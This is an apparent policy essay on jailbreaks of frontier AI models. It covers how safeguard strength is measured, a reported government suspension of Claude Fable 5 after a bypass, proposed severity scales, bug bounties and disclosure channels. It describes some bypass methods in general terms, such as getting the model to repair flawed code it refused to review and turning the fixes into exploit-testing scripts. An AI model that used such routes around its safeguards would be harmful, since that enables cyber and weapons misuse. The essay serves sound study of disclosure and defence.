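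OpenAI's own automated search also fits this explanation. If renting an A100 costs about $1.50 an hour, its 700,000 hours would cost roughly $1 million, or 75 times FAR.AI's estimate, and the search found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI blocked that jailbreak and others before launch, so FAR.AI may also have faced stronger safeguards than UK AISI did in the early rounds.

The results also depend on how "universal" is defined. A jailbreak that answers seven of eight questions would be universal under FAR.AI's definition, because that is more than three quarters, but only high-risk in Anthropic's later challenges. Anthropic's last system had no universal jailbreaks, but its one high-risk jailbreak answered six or seven questions and might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's definition.

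FAR.AI argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest model, since an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, much as some OxyContin users moved to heroin. The argument is strongest for tasks that all the models can do. If only the most capable model can help with an attack, its safeguards still matter even when weaker models have poor ones. UK AISI similarly argues for protecting the most capable systems, because this can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get.

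### Stronger models after GPT-5.6

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company says the model is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during long tasks. It bases this claim on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a collection of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past refusal fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement in the innermost safeguard, but OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke defences that had scored well on fixed collections.

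Two UK AISI tests of the Astra models don't show whether safeguards are getting harder to break, because neither tested the safeguards. UK AISI ran the first with the hacking classifiers switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The second, in December, used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's protections against cyberattacks.

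These tests do show what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test.

Safeguards can therefore become harder to break while the danger from misuse grows. Suppose a new safeguard halves the number of criminals who succeed, but the model it protects lets each successful criminal do four times as much damage. Total damage then doubles. More capable models also give criminals a reason to spend more on jailbreaks, so a price that deterred them last year may not deter them now.

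### Measuring progress

Time is most useful as a measure of difficulty when the same team attacks successive safeguards with the same access and the same definition of success. It should include the hours spent on unsuccessful attempts. For Anthropic's last system, the one high-risk jailbreak took the person who found it 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736 hours. The total is closer to the number of hours someone would have to pay a similar group to work before one of them succeeded.

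Using only successful attempts can also make a safeguard look stronger or weaker by chance. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time among their four systems. However, that figure comes from only one high-risk jailbreak. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally difficult.

The cost of finding a jailbreak combines human work and computing power in one figure, which can be compared with what an attacker hopes to gain. Someone trying to steal $1 million may be willing to spend $14,000, but a bored teenager won't. However, the cost falls when computing gets cheaper or somebody publishes a better search method, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Once a working jailbreak is public, everyone else can use it for almost nothing.

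The rates OpenAI and Anthropic reported count different things and can't be converted into one another. OpenAI's 10.0% was the share of hacking tasks completed with one jailbreak, its 91.5% was the share of requests refused, and Anthropic's 0.5 per 100,000 was the number of high-risk jailbreaks divided by all attempts. A better rate on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a new safeguard will withstand attacks designed for it.

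The number of jailbreaks left would be the best evidence of whether repairs are using them up, but it is the hardest to measure. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Developers could treat the jailbreaks found by two independent teams of testers as the two catches.

Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks and another finds 15, and five are the same. The first team found a third of the second team's jailbreaks, so if all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, the first team's 20 are about a third of the total, which would be about 60. The teams have found 30 different ones, which leaves about 30. If they had found only one in common, the estimate would be 300, with 266 still to find.

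This method will usually give too low a number, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks and miss the same difficult ones. It also requires a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Two reports of a software flaw match if they point to the same mistake in the code, but jailbreaks can differ slightly in wording or combine several techniques. A practical rule would be to count two jailbreaks as the same if a fix for one also blocks the other.

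UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that many jailbreaks remained after each round of repairs, at least for experts with inside access. We can't tell from this whether there were dozens or millions, or whether OpenAI had removed most of the ones a less skilled attacker could find.

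## What happened when a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026 the US government learned of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and imposed export controls on it. According to CNAS, the government had never used such powers against an AI model before. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and then stayed offline for more than two weeks. The government and Anthropic both accepted that researchers had got past one of the model's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much that mattered and had no agreed way to settle the question.

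### Three days of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also gave the classifiers an unusually large safety margin.

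According to SC Media, outside testers at UK AISI had already developed a jailbreak against the launch version within a few hours. It worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, UK AISI could also get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, but not a complete, long attack. UK AISI called these results interim and warned that the times didn't measure how strong the safeguards were, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

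Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and it repeated the claim at the end of the month. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that opens up a wide range of hacking tasks. Under that definition, the claim is compatible with UK AISI's results, because UK AISI hadn't managed the longest tasks. UK AISI's jailbreak might have met FAR.AI's looser definition. Someone who read only Anthropic's statement could easily have concluded that expert testers had achieved much less than they did.

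Amazon's researchers reported a different bypass that week. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about the finding. Officials asked the National Security Agency to help review it, and the agency said it believed people could remove Fable 5's safeguards.

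Accounts of the talks on Friday 12 June come mostly from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

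The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

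### Finding a flaw by fixing it

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read Amazon's findings and described them publicly. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then turned its repairs, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the patches.

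A classifier has trouble with a case like this because a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, and a script that tests the repair may have to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. An ordinary programming request can therefore produce much of what the classifier blocks when someone asks for it directly. Security teams often use a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, to understand and fix the flaw. Amazon's concerns centred on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

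In its first statement Anthropic said only that the model had found a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then it had also tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

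If Anthropic ran these tests fairly, they are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't extracted anything unusual, but weaker evidence about what others could do with the technique. Known or planted flaws may be easy to find, so a test that uses them can't show whether the same bypass would let Fable 5 find difficult flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

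Anthropic called the whole finding routine defensive work, which understates it a little by Anthropic's own rules, even if any model could have written that particular exploit. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. The list treats repairing simple or known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other tools can find as low risk, but it treats developing exploits as high risk. Anthropic wants to block exploit development until it can better identify legitimate users.

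### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. On 13 June he wrote on X that a highly credible, trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak, as Fortune (2026) reported. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. Sacks also argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be considered minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

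That argument assumes the point in dispute, which is how much the bypass opened up. It was certainly serious if it opened up Mythos's hacking abilities in general, but Anthropic said it opened up one borderline task. A partner's credibility is a good reason to investigate a report quickly, but not a way to determine which account was true. Anthropic also complained that the order contained no specific details of the danger and that officials had so far offered only "verbal evidence".

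The two sides described the negotiations differently too. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. If the Anthropic source is right about that deadline, the company could only withdraw the model or try something cruder, such as lowering the classifier's threshold.

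The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how officials had learned of this. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. According to HEAL Security, the Commerce Department based the order partly on a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence, which fits that concern. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection. If officials acted partly on other information, the order is a poor guide to how dangerous they thought the jailbreak was.

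### The repair and its price

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The company didn't say how many additional harmless coding requests the classifier flags.

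Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable model that answers blocked requests, could do everything in Amazon's report. Someone who wants only those results can presumably still get them. The repair therefore adds meaningful protection only if the technique could also have unlocked harder tasks, and Anthropic says it couldn't. If Anthropic is right, blocking more requests added very little security, though it did help to get the model back online.

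The suspension and the model's guardrails both hindered people who defend computer systems. More than 100 researchers objected that the suspension was hampering legitimate security work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). After the model returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that affected defenders. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that when its author used Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks, the classifier moved the request to Opus 4.8.

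Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department's own language was more reserved. It referred to "appropriate safeguards" when it allowed limited access to Mythos 5. When it lifted the remaining controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither phrase is a measure of how well the classifier works. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its opinion counts against the suspension, because those safeguards were in place on 12 June.

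The bypass emerged within days of release, after thousands of hours of prior testing. Its severity was harder to judge, though a fairly simple experiment would have helped. An independent team could have used the technique to search for difficult, unknown flaws with Fable 5, then given the same code to Mythos 5 and to weaker models. The government would have been right to worry if Fable 5 found flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 could find, and Anthropic would have been right if Fable 5 found no more than the weaker models did.

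The suspension also interrupted learning. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, but an offline model produces no new data. On 12 June the company said nobody had disclosed a jailbreak to it that had led to a harmful result. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model had been in use for three days and criminals don't report their own jailbreaks.

### A severity scale from 0 to 4

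A rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would probably take every large model off the market. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Somebody therefore has to decide which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it opened a reporting programme on HackerOne at the same time. Graders would score each jailbreak on four axes:

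- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

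Graders add the scores and convert the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). They can raise this level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

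If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that many programs use to keep logs. If a jailbreak had let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have received a higher level. If the same jailbreak led a present-day model to the flaw, the level would be 0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain no new capability.

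By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would get level 0 if Anthropic's comparisons are right and complete. Measuring against other tools makes sense because a safeguard achieves little when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. But the rule lowers the severity rating of one company's jailbreaks whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. If every developer uses the others as its baseline, all their jailbreaks could score low while misuse becomes easier everywhere.

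The draft is also unclear about how to score techniques that are easy to find but not yet public. A technique so easy that it might as well be public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0. Amazon's technique seems to have qualified for either score, since Moussouris considered it easy and Amazon had reported it privately. Ease should probably count for more, because a reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same technique. This one soon became public anyway, when Kahn (2026) described it in Fortune on 15 June. Fable 5 was already offline by then.

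### Who does the grading?

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on 26 June. They overlap with Anthropic's but divide the problem differently:

| What graders assess | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's proposal | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks | Routine work according to Anthropic, a cyberweapon according to Sacks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality | Narrow according to Anthropic, but the NSA believed people could strip away the safeguards |
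| Length of the task | No separate axis | Depth | Several steps, some of them by hand |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | An easy bypass, with manual work afterwards |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Private at first, in the press by 15 June |

Depth, meaning how much of an attack a jailbreak enables, is a useful addition to Anthropic's scale. In two days, UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 progressed from single questions to several harmful steps, but not to a complete attack. Those differences matter a lot to an attacker, and the scale captures them only indirectly, through breadth.

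CNAS would also have the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response, ranging from a patch to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Under this process, officials could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before deciding whether to restrict it.

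Anthropic and its partners are writing a scale for judging their own products. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system for vulnerabilities, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI, so this isn't a neutral recommendation. But developers who score their own products do have a conflict of interest, since a developer that could lose its main product for weeks has a strong reason to give a low score.

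Government graders have conflicts of interest too. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and the NSA exploits software flaws as part of its work. Publishing the tests behind each grade would let outsiders check the grades from either kind of grader, although some details would have to stay private while a jailbreak still worked.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and US agencies long used it to set patch deadlines. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced that approach because a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Anthropic's jailbreak scale could have the same weakness, because its four axes don't include where the model is running. A jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

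In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in the system card for Fable 5.1. If the phrase refers to the new scale, this statement covers only the highest of the five levels. Anthropic was also assessing its own model.

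## Who can report a jailbreak, and on what terms?

Most people who find a jailbreak have to use whatever channel the developer offers, though when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, their chief executive could call the US Treasury secretary. In August 2024 Anthropic began testing an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

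By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paid for some jailbreaks, but they demanded much more secrecy than vendors usually do for software flaws. Several other large developers excluded jailbreaks from their programmes.

### Four channels

OpenAI's bounty began as a series of short contests. In 2025 OpenAI gave researchers three weeks to apply and offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The next round, in spring 2026, had five questions. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* reports that this round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

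Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also runs all year and offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants are authorised to attack a copy of the company's most advanced public model, with the same classifiers, and get free access to it.

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from that model. Its terms, described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, are much looser. Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts jailbreaks of many companies' models and coordinates their disclosure.

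| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, hacking | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and later models | Universal jailbreaks of the latest protected model | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models |
| Payment | $50,000, with smaller awards possible | Up to $35,000 | None | Bounties |
| Admission | By application | By application | Anyone | Outside researchers |
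| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Researchers may publish once they agree the timing | Publishes some jailbreaks |
| Who grades | OpenAI | Anthropic, with an internal rubric | Anthropic | 0DIN, with public scoring systems |

Anthropic and OpenAI pay only people they have admitted to their programmes, and Anthropic's open programme, which covers hacking, doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure, not because hacking is more dangerous than biology. They may be right, but an open programme that paid would attract the kind of worthless AI-written reports that overwhelmed curl. Detailed answers about biological weapons are also more dangerous to share than proof that a model found an old software flaw.

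The biology rewards are fairly large compared with those for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI raised its security bounties in November. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

But a jailbreak hunter may work for a long time and earn nothing. In Anthropic's last published challenge, participants spent about 1,736 hours without getting answers to all eight questions. If one of them had succeeded in the next hour and collected today's $35,000 reward, that would have been about $20 per hour of the group's work.

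### The companies that exclude jailbreaks

Even developers with a jailbreak bounty exclude jailbreaks from their main programmes. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real danger but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward requests for general improvements.

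That rule makes sense for a bug bounty, because engineers can only close a report if they know what would count as a fix. But it could also disqualify a dangerous jailbreak for being hard to fix.

According to *FLARE-AI*, a survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports of content violations elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them describe a method that worked on many requests, and neither came with a commitment that anyone would act.

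Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. xAI's bounty page directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on his message, but he had no way of knowing whether the danger remained.

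Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. However, the policy's promises about replies and publication seem to cover only software vulnerabilities, so someone reporting a jailbreak doesn't know what to expect on either.

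Some researchers don't use the existing channels because they haven't heard of them. Longpre and colleagues found that many people who study AI flaws didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Publicizing these channels better might keep some jailbreaks off social media, even if the terms stayed the same.

### Secrecy after the fix

Researchers who join a paid programme have to accept its confidentiality terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they are taking part, but they need the company's consent to discuss any jailbreak, including one it has resolved.

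Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and believe the NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

Developers have a good reason not to disclose working jailbreaks. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it at once, whereas attackers usually have to turn a published software flaw into an exploit first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

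A jailbreak can also remain dangerous after the first fix. Variants may still get through, and the same jailbreak may work on another company's unpatched model or on downloaded copies that the developer can't update. A 45-day disclosure deadline like CERT/CC's would therefore be riskier for a working jailbreak than for most software flaws.

This is a reason to hide the prompt, but not to hide that somebody found a jailbreak, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish these facts about some jailbreaks. Under the NDAs, they also control which other results become public.

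Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would work for many jailbreaks, but sometimes a general description gives the method away. For example, the statement that Fable 5 would repair flaws it refused to look for revealed most of Amazon's technique.

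### Who decides what counts

Anthropic alone decides how much a biological jailbreak is worth, using a rubric that outsiders can't read. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to give jailbreaks low grades, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. Gleave says that developers contest even FAR.AI's severity ratings.

Companies also grade reports of software flaws in their own products. But the main check on an unfair grade is the finder's threat to publish, which an NDA removes.

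A developer has some reason to keep a biology rubric private, because it describes what a correct answer contains, and that could help someone build a weapon. But the developer could publish the number of questions, the level of detail an answer needs and the reward for partial success without revealing any answers. OpenAI did some of this for its GPT-5.5 bounty, which offered the full reward for a single prompt that got answers to all five questions without triggering moderation. Smaller awards were at OpenAI's discretion.

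Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public rubrics and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. Outsiders could use these figures to detect a habit of giving low grades, even if every jailbreak stayed secret. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from better terms, but that doesn't weaken the argument for a right of appeal.

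### Warning other developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Many entries on 0DIN's public list affect several models. After Fable 5 went offline, 0DIN claimed that 11 bypasses it already had on file worked on that model too. The claim fits the pattern, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the 11 were, and 0DIN offers products that scan for such flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer. On a plain reading of Anthropic's biology terms, the researcher would need Anthropic's consent. Someone admitted to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes could earn $85,000 for one jailbreak that defeated both companies' safeguards. But if they reported it to Anthropic first, they might then need permission to tell OpenAI, and could lose the larger reward if Anthropic refused.

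In its software policy, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and its hacking programme also lets them report a jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a competitor might leak the method or advertise that Claude had failed, but it already accepts that risk in these two cases. It could easily add the same permission to the biology programme, perhaps limited to named security contacts at each company.

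Developers may already warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But outsiders don't know how much the members use it, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use the agreement heavily and to publish information about how much they use it.

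### Is silence a legal strategy?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that some companies ignore jailbreak reports because they fear being sued. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a danger could help a plaintiff prove that the developer was negligent. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after public criticism.

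This argument is weaker than the rest of their case. OpenAI's testimony shows that it cares about liability, but OpenAI also pays people to report some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because the sender keeps a copy and can later prove that the company was warned. Small safety teams, an excess of poor reports or Google's belief that individual fixes achieve little could also explain the silence.

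### Legal protection for testers

Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks a developer's rules, because the tester has to try to get forbidden answers. The developer could close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow established disclosure practices. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for that testing.

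The paper's main condition for the legal promise is that the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Anthropic's May 2026 policy still leaves that judgement to the company's "sole determination", though it generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. Jailbreaks are outside that programme's scope, so it isn't clear that the promise protects people who look for them. One company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

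The technical safe harbour is harder to offer to everyone. A genuine tester may need hundreds of attempts, but if anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to be a tester, criminals would do so too. Developers could accept reports from everyone while exempting only approved testers from bans. Anthropic's special access for bounty participants works roughly this way, but Anthropic alone chooses the participants.

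*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper in which 34 authors called for legal protection, standard reports and a shared system for distributing them. HackerOne supported the call, as Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

### One report for several companies

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year from people whose identities it had verified. Outside specialists would help it grade the reports, and it would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

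The embargo would have to allow for the slowest company. Suppose a jailbreak affects six developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of blocking it within 30 days. The chance that all six have done so by then is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The clearing house would often have to choose between extending the embargo and publishing while at least one model was still vulnerable. It could help the slower companies block the jailbreak sooner by giving them the examples that others had used to retrain their classifiers.

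FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, helps people report flaws in AI systems. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs reports of such material to the authorities, because even keeping the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, the reporter must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a standard machine-readable file and suggests where to send it.

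One place to report a jailbreak is VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

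A tool that sends one report to several organisations could save reporters a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. But at launch their tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Researchers tested prototypes on flaws they had already found, which improved the form but doesn't show whether more jailbreaks will get reported or fixed, and developers can still ignore a well-written report.

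Sending a jailbreak to more people makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which removes one target for thieves, but each recipient still has a copy. Reporters can limit the risk by sending the full method only to companies whose models it affects.

### When is a jailbreak fixed?

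CERT/CC's process works best when a flaw is in an identifiable piece of software. If several products contain the same faulty component, its developers can fix it once and announce which version is safe. When a jailbreak affects six companies' models, there is no shared component to fix, so each company has to retrain its own safeguards. The jailbreak may also work 80% of the time on one model and 10% on another.

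A company can also replace a classifier without changing the model's name, so a reporter may not know which version of the safeguards they defeated. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model or leave the other details to an open text box.

A clearing house could publish the date of a test, the number of jailbreak variants tested and the share that worked, rather than declare the jailbreak fixed. It would need to repeat the test after later updates.

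Some jailbreaks may never have a satisfactory fix. Moussouris wrote that Amazon's technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence, as Kahn reported. Anthropic's new classifier blocked nearly all uses of the technique but also produced more false positives, much as she had predicted. In such a case, an embargo that lasts until a fix is ready could last forever, so it needs a final date. On that date the finder could publish a general warning but still withhold the working prompt.

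Proving that a jailbreak works can also be dangerous. A security researcher can demonstrate a software flaw on a test computer, but the most direct proof of a biological jailbreak is an answer that might help somebody make a weapon. Sending the whole answer creates another copy of it, while redacting it makes the report harder to judge. A safer option would be to send only the method and let graders reproduce the answers on a secure system. The graders would need access to the model, a set of test questions and enough biological expertise to tell a useful answer from a wrong one. The developers already have these, so an independent clearing house would probably need their cooperation to grade biological jailbreaks.

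## When does release teach defenders more than attackers?

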